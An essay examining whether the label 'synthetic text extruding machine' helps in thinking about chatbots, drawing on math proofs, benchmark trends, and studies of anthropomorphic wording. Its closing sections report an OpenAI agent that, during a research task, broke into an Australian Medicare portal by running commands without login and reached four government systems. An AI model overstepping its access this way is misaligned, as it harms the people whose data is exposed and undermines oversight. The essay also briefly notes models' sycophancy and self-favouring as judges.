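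In *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition*, Yuen complains that one of OpenAI's papers explains the routine setup at length but introduces the crucial step deep in the fourth section "without any fuss or fanfare". There is a Lean proof, but it did not help him understand the result.

This supports the label better than a wrong answer would. A mathematician who wanted colleagues to understand the proof would have told them where the new idea was. OpenAI's paper reads as though nobody had thought about what its readers needed, which is roughly what Bender would expect of text without communicative intent. The evidence is weak, since human mathematicians write badly too, and Yuen wished that OpenAI had "spent a couple more prompts" on the writing. It also has no bearing on whether the model solved the problem, and neither does DeMillo and Lipton's argument, which is about how people come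 to understand mathematics. OpenAI calls such manuscripts a form of "raw research data" and has asked outside experts to organise groups to study them.

### Paid work and outdated findings

Mathematics suits reinforcement learning because a program can check many of the answers. The work done in ordinary jobs is harder to check this way. In October 2025, Mazeika and colleagues introduced the Remote Labor Index, which measures how often AI agents complete freelance projects that clients had paid for at least as well as a human professional. The best agent at the time scored 2.5 percent. Thirteen months later, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reported 41.3 percent for Claude Fable 5.2, and about 21 percent for both Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

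Fable 5.2 still fell short of the professional on more than half of the projects, so a client would be wise to check its work. But a conclusion from 2025 that AI agents could do almost none of such projects would now be badly wrong.

Queen and Zou (2026), in *The shelf life of LLM findings*, tested how quickly such conclusions go out of date. They repeated the tests behind 50 widely cited findings about LLMs on 20 models that eight developers released between July 2024 and September 2026. For each finding, they fitted a trend and estimated how much of the original effect was left at the end of September 2026, on a scale from 0 (none) to 1 (as strong as in the original paper). They called a finding expired if it scored 0.2 or lower.

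By that standard, 22 findings (44 percent) had expired. Another 17 (34 percent) had weakened, 8 (16 percent) persisted and 3 (6 percent) had become stronger. Most of the expired findings were about mistakes that newer models no longer make, such as miscounting letters, losing facts in the middle of long documents and giving up a correct answer when the user objects. Five of the nine findings about reasoning had expired.

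Invented citations are the most telling example because Bender and Hanna complained in 2023 that synthetic text sounds authoritative without citing real sources. That year, Walters and Wilder asked ChatGPT for short literature reviews, looked up every work it cited, and found that 55 percent didn't exist. Queen and Zou sent the same prompts to recent models, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5, and found that these rarely make up references, though some models still do.

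The findings that grew stronger are more awkward for enthusiasts. Models that act as judges favour their own output more than they used to, and models' praise follows the user's preferences more closely. Models have also become worse at picking random numbers evenly. They invent software package names less often and are less susceptible to malicious prompts, but both problems remain. Queen and Zou's results support being careful about which model a criticism describes, but not a general claim that criticism of LLMs goes out of date. In *The Shelf Life of LLM findings*, Turner (2026) cites an April 2026 journal article which reported that doctoral students outperformed "generative AI" on written questions, but had tested GPT-4o, a model from 2024.

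### The model and the system around it

Manny, a Goodreads reviewer who uses LLMs to make picture books for language learners, makes a related complaint in *Manny's review of The AI Con*. He likes Bender's work on computational grammars but says that she ignores the tasks AI does extremely well, such as chess and Go, "or defines them away". The chess example doesn't count against the label, since a chess program isn't a text extruder. His point about retrieval-augmented generation, in which software looks up documents and adds them to the prompt, is more relevant. He finds it incredible that Bender and Hanna never mention it. He accepts that an LLM on its own will always make many mistakes, but says that one with access to databases and the web can make far fewer.

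Margaret Mitchell, a co-author of the 2021 parrots paper, answers this kind of objection in her 2026 post "No, 'AI' is not a Stochastic Parrot" by distinguishing the LLM from the larger system that contains it. Under this distinction, the search engine, the database and the program that runs code are not part of the LLM, so what they add to a chatbot's performance doesn't refute a claim about LLMs.

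The distinction answers Manny's point about retrieval, but it doesn't account for reinforcement learning, which changes the numbers inside the LLM itself. It also doesn't account for the unit distance proof, which OpenAI says came from a general-purpose reasoning model without special training for mathematics or added software to search through proof strategies. Bender also applies the label to whole chatbots, so anyone who defends it in Mitchell's way has to use it more narrowly than Bender does.

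Another reply, roughly Salvaggio's, is that the label concerns what a model is, not how well it performs. He grants that it is useful when a model reads a live timetable and correctly tells you whether your train has left. But he thinks this changes little about meaning, because the timetable is just more text in the prompt. "A dog can go to church, but it cannot be Catholic," he writes. His version of the stochastic parrot is a system that produces fluent text without informed intention or accountability, and a system could fit that description and still prove theorems.

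### What the label predicts

Salvaggio's reply is coherent, but it has a drawback. Calling something a text extruder either implies limits on what it can do or doesn't.

If the label implies limits on what models can do, people can test those limits. Bender and Hanna wrote in 2023 that LLMs can't reason, but OpenAI's models have since settled questions that mathematicians had left open for decades. At the museum in 2025, Bender said that apparent reasoning measures only how closely a system models its training text, which is hard to reconcile with a correct answer that no text contained. She also advised people to refuse synthetic text in schools, hospitals and courts, arguing that it is worse than nothing there. That is also a claim about performance, and it may be true of some uses and false of others. Testing it would require comparing outcomes with and without the chatbot for each use.

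If the label implies no limits on what models can do, the proofs and the freelance projects don't count against it. But then a hospital can't use the label to judge whether a chatbot's summaries are accurate enough to use, and nobody can cite it as a reason to doubt the next proof before checking it. Calling a chatbot an "extruder" would then mean that there is no speaker who means what the text says or answers for it.

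A defender might take a middle position, using the label to warn that the output will be unreliable in unfamiliar cases without ruling anything out. This is sensible, and it may well be what many people mean by the phrase. But it is a prediction about performance, so it needs a stated error rate for a named model on a particular kind of task, and that rate may be different next year.

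## Whether the name helps people think clearly about chatbots

Bender and Hanna want new names for chatbots because they think the usual ones help the industry sell its products. They object most to "artificial intelligence", which they call a marketing term that companies use when they profit from making a product seem like a person. They point out that a calculator is far better than people at arithmetic, but nobody sells it as AI.

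Bender (2026) says in *Artificial Intelligence* that the term "artificial intelligence" was a sales pitch from the start. John McCarthy coined it in a 1955 grant proposal for a summer project at Dartmouth. He and his three co-authors, including Claude Shannon, needed a name for a mixed set of problems. It had to appeal to a funder and distance their project from Norbert Wiener's related work on cybernetics.

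### "Automation" instead of "AI"

Bender and Hanna prefer to talk about automation, which they divide into five types: decision making, classification, recommendation, transcription or translation, and text and image generation.

One of their cases shows why the distinction is useful. In January 2020, Detroit police arrested Robert Williams in front of his two young daughters. Software had searched 49 million photos and wrongly matched his driving licence picture to a still from a video of a theft. It is more useful to call this a classification error than an "AI error", which explains very little, because the more specific term leads people to ask better questions, such as how often the software picks the wrong face and why the detectives trusted it.

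The scheme works less well for chatbots, because it sorts tasks, and a single LLM can now do tasks of all five types. A manager can paste fifty CVs into a chatbot and ask for the best three, which is automated decision making by a text generator. Bender's article describes the systems that people call AI as "all purpose-built". That is true of a chess program but not of a chatbot that translates, reads scanned pages and writes code. Bender and Muldowney partly concede this when they write that people can use "synthetic media extruding machines" to approximate text recognition, but they deny that this justifies using the machines in research or journalism.

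Bender's own questions handle chatbots better than the five types do. She told Hendrix (2025), in *Taking on the AI Con*, that after dropping the term "AI" people should ask what goes in, what comes out, and whether that input could sensibly lead to that output. A recording of speech contains enough information for a transcript, but a photo of a face can't reveal whether the person is a criminal, because that is a social category. If a system passes this test, she would then ask how its makers evaluated it, whether that evaluation matches the intended use, and what recourse people have if it harms them.

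The answers to these questions can differ between uses of the same chatbot. If a tenant pastes in a lease and asks for a summary, the prompt contains all the information needed. If the tenant asks whether the landlord will sue, it probably doesn't. The chatbot is a "text extruder" in both cases, so the name doesn't help people tell the two uses apart.

### Ridicule as a method

Bender and Hanna also invite readers of their book to imagine scare quotes around "AI" or to replace the term with a ridiculous phrase. Their favourites include "mathy maths", "a racist pile of linear algebra" and SALAMI, short for Systematic Approaches to Learning Algorithms and Machine Inferences. They call this strategy "ridicule as praxis", where praxis means putting theory into practice. Bender told GeekWire that ridicule gets people into the habit of rejecting ridiculous claims, and that it feels "empowering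 to laugh at them".

That is a good reason to make jokes among people who already have doubts. An employee whose boss has just bought a "reasoning engine" may find it easier to ask awkward questions after thinking of it as SALAMI. But it is a weaker reason to expect the jokes to persuade people who like chatbots. Bender and Muldowney have noticed that such people often take criticism of the technology as criticism of themselves. When people warn that strong statements will turn others away, Bender and Muldowney dismiss this as a way of saying "This makes me uncomfortable". They may sometimes be right, but a guess about why people give the warning doesn't show whether mockery puts off undecided listeners.

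### The advice on humanlike wording

Bender has also given more practical advice, together with Nanna Inie of the IT University of Copenhagen. On 25 June 2026, Bender and Inie (2026), in *How to talk about "AI" without adding to the anthropomorphization*, explained how to avoid anthropomorphising language, which describes a computer system as if it were a person. They recommend describing systems by what people build or use them to do, treating people as the ones who act, and avoiding metaphors that make software sound like a thinker. They also want replacements to be as self-explanatory as possible, so that writers can use them without stopping to explain. Here are some of their suggestions:

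| Usual wording | Replacement |
|---|---|
| artificial intelligence | probabilistic automation |
| speech recognition | automatic transcription |
| chatbots are good at … | chatbots are good for … |
| hallucination | undesirable output |
| chatbot | conversation simulator |
| ChatGPT assisted students | the students used ChatGPT |
| AI agent | probabilistic, unverified software manipulator |

Some of these are clear improvements. "Automatic transcription" describes the task, and "good for" makes a writer think about who is using the chatbot and why. "Undesirable output" is less helpful, since it covers both a rude reply and an invented citation. Bender and Inie like the replacement for "AI agent" partly because it produces the "suitably gross" adjective "PUSMic", so even their practical advice includes some ridicule.

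"Synthetic text extruding machine" meets only part of this standard. It doesn't suggest a thinker, and it correctly describes the output as text. But it doesn't mention what people use the machine for, and it is far from self-explanatory, since someone hearing it for the first time would probably have to ask what extruding has to do with text. "Conversation simulator" and the ordinary term "text generator" are both easier to understand. Bender and Inie nevertheless use the phrase twice in the same newsletter, once to explain what an LLM is.

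### One headline in three versions

In a social media post, Bender told journalists to stop writing about synthetic text extruding machines as if they had thoughts to communicate. "ChatGPT can't admit anything, nor self-report," she wrote. Suppose that a user asks ChatGPT when a bridge opened and gets the answer 1932. The user types that this is wrong, and ChatGPT produces an apology and a new date, 1934. A journalist could report this in three ways:

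1. **Usual style:** ChatGPT admits it was wrong.
2. **Functional style:** After a user typed that 1932 was wrong, ChatGPT output an apology and the date 1934.
3. **With the label:** The synthetic text extruding machine extruded an apology.

The word "admits" in the usual headline is misleading in two ways. It suggests that ChatGPT reviewed its answer, recognised a mistake and acknowledged it. It also implies that 1932 was wrong, because people can only admit what is true.

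A reader of the functional version learns that the user's objection came first and that the apology isn't evidence for either date. This matters because older chatbots often gave up correct answers when users objected. If ChatGPT had looked up the bridge in an archive before changing the date, the journalist could report that in the same style, and the reader would have a reason to believe 1934.

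The version with the label makes it clear that nobody has confessed to anything, and it is the funniest of the three. But it leaves out the user, the objection and both dates, and it would be just as true if the first answer had been right. Adding the missing facts would fix this, but those facts would then provide all the explanation.

### Whether wording changes trust

One argument for careful wording is that humanlike descriptions make people rely on software too much. Bender and Inie wrote in *We Need to Talk About How We Talk About 'AI'* (January 2026) that such language "promotes misplaced trust, over-reliance, and dehumanization". They had already tested the claim about trust with two other researchers and found little support for it.

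Inie, Druga and colleagues (2024), in *From "AI" to Probabilistic Automation*, invented eight pairs of similar products, such as two drones or two personal assistants. They wrote two short pitches for each product, one with humanlike wording and one without. The humanlike pitches described software as thinking, acting or communicating, or used biological terms such as "neurons". Participants saw all eight pairs, with the humanlike pitch for one randomly chosen product in each pair and the plain pitch for the other. They then chose which product they would trust more for their own use, which they thought would give users better output, or both.

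The researchers recruited 954 people for two studies. On personal trust, participants chose the product with the humanlike pitch 2,544 times out of 4,985, or 51 percent of the time. They also chose it 51 percent of the time for better output. Neither result differs significantly from an even split. If every choice is treated as independent, the true share for personal trust is roughly between 49.6 and 52.4 percent, so any overall effect on these choices was probably small.

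There were exceptions. Participants preferred humanlike pitches for personal assistants in both studies, although the second study used a different kind of humanlike wording. In the first study, they preferred plain pitches for drones. People aged 61 to 65 strongly preferred humanlike wording. The researchers made many comparisons, so some of these differences may be due to chance.

The experiment has limits and does not rule out Bender and Inie's claim. Participants had to choose one product even if they distrusted both, and many of those who explained their choices described picking the lesser of two evils. Two of the products were called Judy and Cameron, and Bender and Inie now count human names as anthropomorphising, so even the plain pitches may have been anthropomorphising to some degree. Participants never used the products. Everett, Claessens and colleagues distinguish trust from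 trusting behaviour in *Principles for understanding trust in artificial intelligence*, and a person may well say that a chatbot is untrustworthy and then follow its advice.

In their January article, Bender and Inie cite other research that supports them more directly, which found that people associate "artificial intelligence" with more competence than terms such as "decision support systems" or "sophisticated statistical models". They also cite a 2025 article reporting that people who know less about AI are more willing to use it, and they argue that better language could help educate people. But that finding is a correlation and concerns knowledge rather than wording, so it can't show that changing the wording would make anyone more careful.

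This evidence all concerns humanlike or technical terms. Inie and colleagues compared humanlike pitches with plain ones and didn't test mocking ones, so we can't tell from their experiment whether "text extruder" makes people more cautious or only amuses people who are already cautious.

### A loaded name for many uses

One objection is that "extruder" is itself a loaded term, and a source that Bender and Inie quote with approval strengthens this objection. In 1976 the computer scientist Drew McDermott warned colleagues against giving their programs flattering names. He wrote that a researcher who calls a program's main loop "UNDERSTAND" is begging the question. He advised using a meaningless name such as "G0034" instead, and then trying to convince people that G0034 performs some part of understanding.

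"Extruder" breaks McDermott's rule in the opposite direction, because anyone who uses it has already assumed that a chatbot understands nothing, which is the point in dispute. A defender could answer that "AI" and "assistant" are loaded too, and that companies have far more money than Bender to promote their terms. That justifies the label as a slogan but doesn't make it a good term for an investigation. "LLM" is better there because it is much closer to a neutral name like McDermott's G0034.

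The label doesn't always stop Bender from considering a use on its merits. She told GeekWire that she came close to accepting one use in video games, where "the synthetic text extruding machine" could make characters' dialogue livelier. She reasoned that players don't need facts from fiction, but that biases in the model could turn the characters into bigots. Both reasons came from thinking about games, and she could have given the same ones about a "text generator".

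Steven Poole objects in his Guardian review that *The AI Con* lumps other kinds of AI in with text generators. The five types are a partial answer, and in 2026 Bender and Muldowney called separating the technologies "one key step" in any discussion of AI. But the book is still open to this objection because of its title and its use of "mathy maths" as a substitute name for the whole category. The phrase "text extruder" is less open to it because it covers only systems that generate text, though it still lumps together a homework helper, a theorem prover and an agent with access to someone's email.

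Blix and Glimmer, who are also critics of the industry, argue in *Deflating “Hype” Won’t Save Us* that exposing hype is "dangerously inadequate" for understanding what is going on. They mention officials revoking visas because AI tools flagged someone's speech. Such a tool can ruin a person's life whether or not it works as advertised, so readers who have learned only to laugh at it may underestimate the danger.

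### Text that runs as a command

Underestimating chatbots matters most when the subject is catastrophic risk. Bender and Hanna's book opens with a US Senate forum in late 2023, where Chuck Schumer, then the majority leader, asked everyone for their p(doom), their estimate of the chance that machines will kill us all. The answers ranged from 0 to 90 percent. Bender and Hanna consider such figures fantasy and a distraction from harms like Williams's arrest. In her thread on Q* that November, Bender used the label to ridicule the fear of such a catastrophe.

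The joke in the name is effective against stories in which a machine comes to hate people, since a system with no intentions can't hate anyone. Critics answer that a system can do harm without hating anyone, or even meaning anything by its text. An AI agent's software runs the model's text as a command, adds the result to the prompt and runs the model again. If the text is a command to delete a folder, the software deletes the folder.

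In an episode about agents on their podcast in March 2025, Bender and Hanna also warned against connecting text generators to actions in the real world. The word "unverified" in Bender and Inie's name for agents suggests a worry about unreliable output. People who fear for humanity's survival tend to worry more about agents that are very good at achieving their goals in ways nobody approved.

A breach in Australia is closer to the second worry. On 18 June 2026, an OpenAI agent got into a statistics portal of Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. Officials said it was working on a health research task, according to Health Tech World's *OpenAI agent hacks government health portal* (2026). Coker (2026) reported in *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* that it accessed public and non-public files.

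*OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026), a post on the news blog Bot Mutiny, gives more detail, drawing on the Guardian and other outlets. OpenAI told the Australian agency that its model could run commands on the server without logging in, by submitting them to the public interface for reports. The model reached four government systems. OpenAI says it discovered this in mid-August, while reviewing earlier training and evaluation activity. It notified the agency on 10 September, 84 days after the breach, in an email to a public inbox.

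The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable", according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). His government announced plans for an AI safety regulator in November, ABC News reported in *Australia to launch AI safety regulator after OpenAI's breach* (2026).

The breach isn't evidence that the agent wished anyone harm or understood what Medicare is. It was also a minor intrusion, far less serious than human extinction. Bender could accept every reported fact and still say that the model's text had no meaning.

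But the breach does show that text can do harm even if it lacks meaning. The server ran the instructions without anyone having to make sense of them, and they did harm because they worked. Someone who knew only that OpenAI makes text extruders might have expected a wrong figure about Medicare, but probably not a break-in. "Probabilistic, unverified software manipulator" is a clumsy name, but it would have been a better warning.

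Bender and Inie's advice to treat people as the ones who act is also useful, up to a point. Albanese's media release described "a rogue AI agent" that had "infiltrated government websites", according to Bot Mutiny's *Australia to Require AI Incident Reporting and Weigh Criminal Law Changes* (2026). Following Bender and Inie's advice, this might become "OpenAI ran software that broke into four government systems, and told the government 84 days later." That makes it much clearer who is accountable for the breach. But it could also imply that OpenAI hacked Australia on purpose, whereas the company says the incident was unintentional. An accurate report has to include both that OpenAI was responsible for running the agent and that the model, not an employee, found the way in.
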